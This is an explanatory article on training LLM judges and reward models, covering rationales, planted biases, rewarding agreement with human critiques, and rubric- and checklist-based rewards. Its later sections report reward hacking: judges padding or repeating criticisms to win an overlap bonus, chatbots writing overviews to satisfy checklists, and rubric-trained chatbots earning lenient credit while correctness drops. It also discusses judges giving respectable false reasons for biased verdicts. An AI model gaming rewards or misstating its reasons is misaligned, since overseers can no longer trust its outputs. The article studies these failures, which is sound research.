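Con-J's lead over the scalar model is statistically significant only on creative writing, and rationales make no significant difference anywhere. These results support the argument for reusing the language model, since the verdict-only judge also reuses it, but they don't support the claim that reasons make predictions more accurate.

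### Does writing a rationale regularise the judge?

Ye and colleagues expected rationales to help in another way, as a form of regularisation, which means any pressure that keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. They start from an identity:

$$P(v \mid p) = \sum_r P(v \mid r, p)\, P(r \mid p)$$

The probability of a verdict $v$ is a sum over all the rationales $r$ that could precede it. Training on whole judgments gives a loss with two parts, $-\log P(v \mid r,p)$ for the verdict and $-\log P(r \mid p)$ for the rationale. The paper argues that this spreads the bias in the labels over both parts, so that less of it falls on the verdict, and that learning to write rationales makes the model represent the answers better. The 2024 version also claimed that the bias affects rationales less than verdicts, but the published version drops that claim.

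The argument needs it, though, because the identity holds for any text, including "Answer 1 is longer". Suppose the wrong answer in a pair is longer, and the judge gives length as its reason with probability $q$, gives correctness otherwise, and always follows its reason. The judge is then right with probability $1-q$. Rationales reduce the bias only if $q$ is lower than the chance that a judge without rationales would choose by length, and the identity doesn't guarantee that. The labels can't guarantee it either, because the filter accepts both reasons if the labels leave correctness and length confounded, as in the two-weight example.

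A better argument is that if the labels do not favour either reason, training may leave $q$ near its value in the untrained model. If that model already tends to judge maths by correctness, its verdicts would then also tend to follow correctness, because it has to write the reason first. A verdict-only judge, by contrast, can tie its verdict directly to length. On this account, the protection against length bias comes from the reasons the model already tended to give, so a model that tended to praise length would have none.

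The two-part loss also corresponds to only the imitation term in the loss that trained Con-J, and that term has a weight of one millionth. A version of Con-J trained by imitation alone scored 64.2 percent on maths, barely above the untrained model's 63.4. The contrast term covers both the rationale and the verdict, but it favours whatever distinguishes accepted judgments from rejected ones, so it can pass a bias in the labels on to the rationales.

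Earlier evidence on whether rationales make models less reliant on superficial cues is mixed. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six small language models to answer questions, with and without human-written rationales, and tested them on questions where a superficial cue pointed to the wrong answer. Training with rationales tended to help when there were few examples and hurt when there were many, though the results varied by model and task. The models wrote each rationale after the answer, so it could not guide the answer. The study is therefore a fair test of rationales as an additional training target, but not of reasoning before a verdict.

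Ye and colleagues offer a second argument, which is closer to the one about habits. They compare training to minimising

$$\ell(\theta) = \ell_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before training and the second term holds the new parameters near them. If those parameters are already close to a good judge's, staying near them limits the damage from biased labels. The scalar model's new layer starts from random values, so it has less to hold on to. The formula is an analogy, since the actual training has no such term, and the assumption about the starting point needs evidence.

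### Planting a bias on purpose

For the planted-bias experiment, the team selected maths pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, then altered a share $\gamma$ of the training pairs. To plant a formatting bias, they used GPT-4o to rewrite correct answers in everyday language and wrong ones in formal mathematical language. To plant a verbosity bias, they had it restate the correct answer's main points without adding information, and added the restatement to the end of that answer. A judge could now do well in training by relying on tone or length. With $\gamma = 1$, every judge exceeded 99 percent accuracy on its training data.

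The team tested the judges on two sets of new pairs, one unaltered and one with the bias reversed, so that the wrong answer had the favoured style or the extra length. On the reversed set, Con-J with rationales clearly beat the verdict-only version once $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.2 for formatting and 0.33 for verbosity. It also beat the scalar model when the training data were biased. On the unaltered set, the two versions of Con-J had similar average accuracy.

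That similarity is misleading. For the judges trained with the verbosity bias at $\gamma = 1$, Ye and colleagues split the unaltered pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer.

| Judge | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J, verdict only | 83.0% | 47.1% |
| Con-J, with rationales | 68.0% | 58.7% |

The gap between the columns is 36 points for the judge without rationales and 9 for the judge with them. Part of each gap may exist because one group of pairs is harder, but both judges saw the same pairs, so the difference between the gaps is good evidence that the judge with rationales relied less on length. That judge is less accurate when the longer answer is right, so a developer who tested both on data with the same bias as the training data would choose the judge without rationales, which is more biased.

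Another result fits the explanation based on the model's existing habits. With the formatting bias at $\gamma = 0.33$, Con-J and the scalar model differed on some reversed pairs. The untrained model had been right on 85.6 percent of the pairs where Con-J did better, compared with 49.8 percent of those where the scalar model did better. However, training did more than preserve Con-J's old judgments, since it noticeably outperformed the untrained model on unaltered pairs when $\gamma$ was at most 0.67.

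Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this resistance may also make a judge slow to learn values that differ from those it already has. The planted preference for everyday language counts as a bias in their experiment. But annotators for a children's tutoring service might have good reason to prefer such language, and a judge that resisted their preference would override them.

Judges' starting habits are also biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as prompted judges and found style bias in all of them, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no bias. Three favoured longer responses, GPT-4o had almost no length preference and Claude favoured shorter ones. A rationale that keeps a judge close to its starting habits could therefore preserve a bias as easily as resist one.

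Newer work resembles the experiment but doesn't repeat its comparison of judges trained with and without rationales on the same biased labels. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) builds a similar formatting test, in which wrong answers have equations and headings and correct ones are plain text, but uses it to compare ways of correcting judges through prompts and critiques. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes the training of an empathetic chatbot. With a scalar reward model, responses grew to the maximum permitted length within a few steps, while a generative reward model produced steady improvement and no such jump. The team attributed the failure to the scalar model's training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons. The causal evidence for rationales still comes largely from one small model and one subject, maths, which is a favourable case because a judge's rationale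 can consider whether the answer is correct, a test that poems don't have.

### More accurate verdicts, vaguer reasons

As Con-J trained on more data, its verdicts improved and its rationales became more correct, but the rationales agreed slightly less with the verdicts that followed. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade rationales from six stages of training on ordinary maths data, from 2,000 pairs of judgments to 64,000. They suspect that agreement fell because the labels supervise only the verdict, which therefore improves faster than the reasoning.

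The decline is small. Six graduate students graded a sample of judgments, and the average score for agreement between rationale and verdict was 2.91 out of 3 for the untrained model and 2.87 for Con-J. The average score for correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5. When agreement was low, the rationale was usually vague and did not favour either answer. One problem was to find how many metres of line soldiers must build per day to finish on time. The first answer contained an arithmetic error and the second was right. Con-J's rationale described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as also having a correct result. Con-J then chose the second without explaining why.

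This kind of vagueness can be useful to someone supervising the judge. When GPT-4o gave a rationale a low score for agreement, the verdict was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 85.0 percent overall. However, GPT-4o is a lenient grader, and its agreement scores were higher than the students' wherever the two differed.

The team also found that Con-J's rationales helped the untrained model judge more accurately, and that rationales from later in training helped more. Most rationales make clear which answer they favour, so the untrained model could have improved just by choosing that answer. This weakens the result as evidence of good reasoning.

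Even if a judge's rationales always agreed with its verdicts, they might not disclose its biases. The judge trained on padded answers still did worse when the preferred answer was not longer. If it chose a padded answer for its length but wrote "Answer 1 is more complete", the rationale would support the verdict without disclosing the reason for it. Writing about the arithmetic might also make a judge pay more attention to it and rely less on length, without ever mentioning that length still affects its verdicts.

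Ye and colleagues measured how robust the judges were to the planted biases, but did not report how often judges with planted biases mentioned format or length in their rationales. The rationales they graded came from judges trained on ordinary data. Their design would make such mentions easy to count, because they know which bias they planted and how strongly it affects the verdicts.

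## Training the reasons as well as the verdict

In 2026 several research groups argued that training a judge only on whether its verdict is correct is not enough, because a judge can often be right by luck. They said developers should also reward the judge's rationale, usually by comparing it with the reasons annotators wrote.

### Why a correct verdict proves little

A maths problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. A pairwise comparison has only two. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the responses in a share $s$ of comparisons, which always gives it the right verdict, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy $a$, and the share $g$ of its correct verdicts that are lucky guesses, are

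$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad g = \frac{(1-s)/2}{a} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a reward model guesses at random whenever it can't tell which of two responses is better, then at 80 percent accuracy a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that people who train models on maths can drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones. Neither is possible when the task is to compare two responses.

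The team used HelpSteer3's pairs and written justifications to measure how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. The table compares these results with the share of lucky guesses the formula predicts from each judge's accuracy on the same dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy | Lucky guesses, by the formula | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
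| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65% | 54% | 44% |

The predicted and measured shares are similar, so luck could explain much of the problem. On maths problems, the team found very few correct answers with invalid solutions.

The judge's critique counts as "flawed" here if it shares too few of its main points with the annotators' critique. Some of these flawed critiques are plainly wrong. In one example, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both accurate and prefers one for its structure, while the annotators say that the other contains historical errors. But if the judge found a real error that the annotators had missed, its critique could also count as flawed, so the percentages probably include some sound critiques.

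### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

The team's method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for agreeing with the annotators' reasons. A language model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the decisive arguments in the human critique and in the judge's critique, then counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. With $n_h$ human arguments, $n_j$ arguments from the judge and $m$ matches, the overlap is

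$$S = \frac{2m}{n_h + n_j}$$

and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The judge writes eight judgments of each pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, outcome-only training gets no signal from the pair, but the bonus can still favour the judgments with better critiques. Wrong verdicts get no bonus, because the team found that the critiques accompanying them were nearly always flawed too.

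The threshold can be harsh. If the annotators found a fatal error, that error counts as the only human argument under the matching instructions. A judge that finds it and adds two other decisive arguments has an overlap of 2/(1+3), or exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus.

To choose a measure, the team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. The overlap measure matched 42 of these labels (85.7 percent), though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 93 percent. Still, human critiques clearly helped, since GPT-5 mini's answers matched the labels only 49 percent of the time when the team simply asked it whether each critique was correct.

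*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a larger test on a narrower task. A language model decided whether an LLM judge and a person had rejected an explanation for the same reason, and its decisions matched those of trained raters in 98.6 percent of 300 cases. This shows that a model can recognise when two rationales agree. The 49 examples test the harder question of whether agreement with a human critique shows that a judge's critique is correct.

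### Filling in for missing critiques

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs for RM-NLHF had human critiques. In an early experiment, the team gave the bonus on pairs with critiques and used outcome-only rewards on the rest, and the judge did worse than with outcome-only rewards throughout. The team therefore added an auxiliary model, MetaRM, which reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward. Each training step runs as follows:

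1. The judge writes critiques and verdicts for a batch of pairs.
2. For pairs with a human critique, a program computes the reward from the overlap.
3. MetaRM trains to predict these rewards.
4. MetaRM estimates the bonus for the other pairs.
5. The judge trains on both sets of rewards.

MetaRM has to keep learning because the judge's critiques change during training, and a frozen version became less accurate. In a test within HelpSteer3, using MetaRM with human critiques for half the pairs worked about as well as using human critiques for all of them.

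This saves a lot of annotation, but it applies one group's standards to maths, safety and other data for which nobody gave reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit populations with different preferences.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.) The effect on a chatbot was larger. A chatbot trained against the RM-NLHF judge won 52 percent of comparisons with one trained against an outcome-only judge and lost 39 percent, averaged over four models that compared the responses. Its responses were also shorter.

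Those results don't show that the critiques themselves were better. A separate test assessed the critiques more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers, with instructions to change only what a critique called for. Critiques from the RM-NLHF judge led to correct solutions for 87.2 percent of programming problems, compared with 82.3 percent for critiques from the outcome-only judge. On maths problems the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 percent.

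Judges also learned to exploit the bonus. An early version rewarded only the share of human arguments that a critique recovered, so the judge listed far too many criticisms. The overlap measure penalises surplus arguments, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same criticism. The team then instructed the matching model to score any repetitive critique zero.

### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

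In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a judge's reasons with human reasons point by point. They used GPT-5 to split the written reasons in HelpSteer3 into points, each making one specific criticism. Their test set has 1,000 pairs of responses, with three to seven points per pair. The judge lists five reasons before its verdict, and a language model scores how fully each reason expresses each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so one broad remark can't earn credit for several.

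Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that a judge recovers:

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|H_k|}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the list of human points for pair $k$, and $s_{ij}$ is the score for human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$. The maximum is over all one-to-one matchings $\pi$ of points to reasons.

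In the paper's main example, a user wants advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". The annotators, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the smaller o3-mini all preferred response B, but one model recovered far more of the annotators' points than the other.

| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A omits the name "Tips" | Recovered | Missed |
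| A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Recovered | Missed |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Recovered | Missed |
| Rationale consistency | 0.75 | 0 |

o3-mini praised B's emoji and its clearly labelled options. It also credited B with a heading that promised advertisements of under 100 characters, but did not check their length. Outcome-only training would reward both judgments equally.

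The example also shows how much depends on the human list. The user didn't say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words. If the user meant words, every advertisement in both responses complied, and o3 got credit for repeating the annotators' misreading.

Across 19 models, rationale consistency generally rose with accuracy. One exception was o3-mini, which was about as accurate as o3 but had almost 50 percent lower rationale consistency. Even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the human points. The scores hardly changed when a different language model did the matching, but both matchers used the same list of human points, and the scores do depend on that list.

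The paper calls a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. o3-mini relied on layout and emoji instead of checking whether the responses met the request, and nothing in its judgment suggests such a strategy.

### Multiplying the two rewards

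To train judges, the team multiplies a reward for the verdict by a reward for the rationale:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, h_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the sum, $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. This measure, average precision, gives more credit to matches near the top of the list. Suppose there are four human points and the judge recovers three. The rationale reward is 0.75 if the matches are its first three reasons, but 0.36 if they are its third, fourth and fifth. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list do not lower the reward, so the formula does not discourage long lists.

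Multiplication is stricter than RM-NLHF's bonus. A right verdict with no human reasons earns nothing here, just like a wrong verdict, whereas it still earns 1 under RM-NLHF.

The team also tried rewarding the rationale alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that recovering human reasons and supporting one's own verdict are separate skills in existing models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales supported its verdicts most often, 86.9 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's rationales covered the human reasons best but supported its verdicts only 70.9 percent of the time.

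### What happens to reasons that earn no reward

The clearest results come from two versions of the same judge, one trained on verdicts alone and the other on the product of the two rewards.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only training | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
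| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have missed the difference between them. But the outcome-only judge cited less specific evidence and wrote more remarks such as "Response B is more detailed". Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that careful checking has little effect on a two-way verdict, so the judge drifts towards easier cues.

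Con-J's rationales also became slightly less consistent with its verdicts as training went on, but they became more correct, so outcome-only training doesn't always damage rationales this badly. Con-J was trained on fixed pairs of judgments about maths, while these judges were trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks. Either the training method or the type of task could explain why the results differ.

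The near-disappearance of one-sided praise is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems when it made the human lists. Praise therefore matches nothing on the lists and earns no reward, even when it is a good reason to prefer a response.

The improvement also carried over only weakly to other kinds of writing. On 207 creative-writing pairs from a different group of annotators, rationale consistency rose by 0.014 over the untrained model. Outcome-only training lowered it by 0.071, so the rationale reward mainly prevented a decline on these pairs.

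Accuracy improved more clearly. The table compares the two kinds of training on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests difficult reasoning.

| Base model | RM-Bench, outcome-only | RM-Bench, both rewards | JudgeBench, outcome-only | JudgeBench, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The team then trained a chatbot against each 30B judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard benchmark, the chatbot trained against the new judge scored 69.1, and the one trained against the outcome-only judge scored 62.0. On hard general prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

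### A less favourable comparison

Li and colleagues reran both methods while testing their own, EnGRICH, and found almost no advantage over outcome-only training. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Chatbots trained against the 12B judges showed the same pattern. On Arena Hard, they scored 19.2 when the judge had outcome-only training, 18.9 when it was trained with rationale consistency and 19.7 when it was trained with RM-NLHF.

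Rationale consistency was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it can use only pairs with human reasons, which left it with 12,000 training pairs while the other methods had 60,000. It still roughly matched outcome-only training, which may be a good sign. RM-NLHF did not have this disadvantage, but all the judges were fairly small, and researchers have an interest in their own method coming out ahead.

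EnGRICH also learns from human critiques, so its lead is not evidence against using them. An auxiliary model writes a list of key points for each pair and marks whether the judge's critique covers, omits or misstates each one. These marks set a bonus for correct verdicts and guide another attempt when all the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong.

When the team removed the bonus from the 12B version, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17.1 to 25.8 percent, and average accuracy fell by about two points. Rewarding rationales changes what judges write in all these experiments, but its effect on their verdicts is less consistent.

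Unlike Ye and colleagues, the three teams did not plant a known bias in the training labels. They therefore have only indirect evidence that rewarding rationales makes judges less biased, for example that responses were shorter with RM-NLHF.

### If the human reasons are wrong

All three methods treat agreement with human reasons as a sign of good judgment, but annotators can be mistaken about the responses or about their own motives. Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two answers because of its length, although it contains an error, and writes that it is more accurate. If that is the only human reason, three possible judgments earn these rewards:

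| Judgment | Outcome-only | RM-NLHF | Product of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter answer is better because it is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The longer answer is better because it is longer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The longer answer is better because it is more accurate | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 |

The judgment that gets the highest reward gives a false reason. A judge that chooses by length and gives length as its reason gets no bonus from RM-NLHF and no reward at all from the product. In the two-weight example, the same false reason improved the reward model because training required correctness alone to account for the preference. These rewards have no such requirement, so the judge must still choose the longer answer and learns to give a more respectable reason.

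Occasional false reasons would only add noise. But if annotators share a bias and justify it with the same respectable-sounding reasons, training on those reasons will teach judges both to share the bias and to justify it in the same way.

Cleaning up the reasons solves only part of this problem. GPT-5 was instructed to discard vague and subjective remarks, so it would probably remove a bare "more accurate". But it was also instructed not to make its own evaluation, so it could keep a specific criticism that was wrong.

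One published list includes a doubtful criticism of this kind. A user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. The first response suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have used the word "mesmerized" as a metaphor, and says that the remark "was not a claim that he had been hypnotized". One criticism on the list is that this response does not directly refute the hypnosis claim. A judge that left the criticism out because of the quoted denial would lose credit.

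### Checking reasons against the responses

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid human reasons altogether. They argue that a rationale can differ from an annotator's and still be sound, or resemble it and rest on false claims. Their method, DeCert, gives each rationale three scores from 0 to 1:

- Soundness ($S_{\text{snd}}$) measures whether its claims are true and its inferences follow.
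- Coverage ($S_{\text{cov}}$) measures whether it deals with the issues that matter most.
- Decision support ($S_{\text{dec}}$) measures whether its verified points are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall quality is their geometric mean:

$$Q = \big(S_{\text{snd}}\, S_{\text{cov}}\, S_{\text{dec}}\big)^{1/3}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $Q$ is zero. When all the sampled judgments of a pair reach the right verdict, training favours the judgment with the highest $Q$ over the one with the lowest, provided the gap is large enough.

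One pair of responses calculates how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. The first correctly gives 6.62 hours. The second divides where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Two sampled judgments choose the first response, but one calls the five-minute answer "factually correct" and prefers the first response mainly because it uses the standard rounded speed of light. That rationale scores 0.49, while the one that identifies the error scores 0.98.

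DeCert also made judges recover more human reasons, although it used none in training. On the HelpSteer3 lists, a version of rationale consistency that also rewards good ordering rose from 0.206 to 0.262. This is encouraging for methods that do use human reasons. If training on claims that survive checking moves judges closer to annotators, many of the annotators' reasons probably identify real faults.

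But DeCert needs another source for what counts as important. A language model, GPT-4o mini, lists the important issues for each pair, and in a test on 500 pairs it found only 29 percent of the issues in a human-annotated reference set. The method also fixes the weight of each criterion in advance. For general prompts, completeness has a weight of 0.25 and clarity 0.15, so a developer's view of how much thoroughness matters replaces the annotators'.

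A judge can also choose sensible criteria and then award every one of them to the response it already favours. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a separate model to decide which response wins on a single criterion. This model sees the prompt, both responses and the criterion, but not the judge's overall verdict, so it can't copy it. The judge receives a reward when its decision on each criterion agrees with the separate model's. However, the separate model learns from a teacher model's evaluations, so if the teacher tended to award every criterion to the response it favoured, the separate model may do the same.

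Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish that a judge's rationale reflects how it reached its verdict. A judge could choose the longer response because of its length and still pass every check on the truth and relevance of its claims, as long as it found a real fault in the shorter one.

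## Scoring responses against criteria fixed in advance

A judge that chooses its reasons after reading two responses can choose reasons that suit its verdict. Just and colleagues' model praised the same answer about hormones as direct in one rationale and detailed in another. If a developer had decided beforehand that directness counts and extra detail doesn't, the model could not have used the second reason. Fixed criteria also require the judge to look for the same faults in both responses.

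But the judge must still decide whether each response meets each criterion, and someone must choose the criteria.

### Separate scores for named qualities

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, an early example of a reward model that scores responses against fixed criteria. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It was trained on ratings instead of choices between pairs of responses. Turning ratings into choices discards information, since a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

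A small second network, the gating network, takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight of each rating. It can give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The gating network is trained on pairwise labels, so these labels determine how much each quality counts, although the developers fix the list of qualities.

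The team's argument for this design is that a reader who sees that 60 percent of a score comes from length can remove that part. In practice, most of the ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so ignoring the verbosity rating would have left a length bias inside "helpfulness". The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \operatorname{Corr}_{\mathcal D}\big(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big) = 0, \qquad R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'$$

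Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight of rating $i$ for prompt $x$, and $R$ is the final reward. The team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset $\mathcal D$, in this case UltraFeedback.

Suppose the reference dataset has only four responses. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the corrected helpfulness ratings have no correlation with verbosity.

| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected helpfulness |
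|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

A and B are equally helpful, and so are C and D. In each pair the shorter response now wins, as it should. But A also beats D, although D's original helpfulness rating was two points higher. If D is a legal answer that is long because it covers an important exception, the correction has penalized useful length.

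The method can't avoid this because, as in the two-weight example, the data look the same whether annotators overrate long answers or good answers need more words. The correction treats everything that varies with verbosity as bias. Each $\lambda_i$ is also the same for all prompts, so a penalty that suits the average prompt may be too harsh for legal questions and too mild for yes-or-no ones.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar reward model that supplied its initial parameters. But ArmoRM also trained on additional data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the ratings, the gating network and the correction.

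### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

ArmoRM uses the same 19 qualities for every prompt. A rubric for a single prompt can be more specific, for example by requiring an answer about chest pain to say when to call an ambulance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained chatbots on such rubrics in medicine and science. A language model read each prompt with a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is

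$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

A weighted sum is easy to inspect but can rank responses badly. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to one essential criterion (the right diagnosis) and a combined weight of 1.3 to one important criterion and two optional ones. A response that gives only the right diagnosis scores 1.0/2.3, or 0.43. One that gets the diagnosis wrong but meets the other three criteria scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

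In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in training, but it lets the judge decide how to weigh the criteria, which can let in some of the bias that a fixed list was meant to prevent.

The team tested the single-score version with rubrics from different sources, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

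| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as rubrics written by people, provided the model had a good reference answer to work from. Much of the gain came from the reference answer, which helped even without a rubric. In the main experiments, a generic list of criteria applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

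Those experiments compare rubrics with judges that have no rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also compares them with trained reward models, including ArmoRM. Its method has four steps:

1. Small models write responses of varying quality to an instruction.
2. A larger model lists the ways these responses could fail and turns the list into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.
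3. The larger model scores two new responses on every question. Where code can settle a question, such as whether a text contains three commas, a program checks it too.
4. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one in ordinary pairwise training.

The table shows how the same chatbot performed after training on preferences from different sources. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses meet the requirements in an instruction, and the other two benchmarks measure win rates on general requests.

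| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork, 27B | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The most informative comparison is between the judge with and without checklists, because the model and scoring procedure are nearly the same in both. The checklists improved every result. The programs don't explain the whole difference, since checklists without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. This is good evidence that explicit criteria can improve training. However, the paper's title overstates the result, because checklists had their clearest lead on FollowBench, which tests almost exactly what a checklist rewards, and the Skywork reward model did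 far better on AlpacaEval.

Checklist scores did well in training, even though they agreed with existing preference labels less than ArmoRM's scores did in three of RewardBench's four categories.

The same experiment gives a rough test of ArmoRM's verbosity correction. Training against ArmoRM raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.1 points, but the length-corrected score by only 1.9. The gain from training against Skywork shrank by about the same proportion, from 11.3 points to 5.3. On this one benchmark, ArmoRM's gain seems to have depended on length about as much as Skywork's.

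Developers can combine rubrics with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for problems with definite answers worked better than using either alone. Analysts can also derive criteria from existing preference labels if they can infer the principles behind those labels.

### Training hard against a rubric

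In early experiments with checklists, chatbots sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The team then added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct answer without excess material.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures can occur because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

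At regular intervals, the team measured how often all three models rejected the credit that the chatbot had just begun to earn on a criterion. With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or treated a mention of the right topic as the right claim.

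Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, for both training and the main evaluation. Their improvement on HealthBench was up to 31 percent in relative terms over a judge without rubrics, but some of it may come from GPT-4o-mini counting criteria as met when a stronger judge would not. They also found an improvement of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, where lenient judging of criteria can't inflate the score.

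A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud's team compared the medical chatbot before and after training with the stronger judge. The three leading models preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

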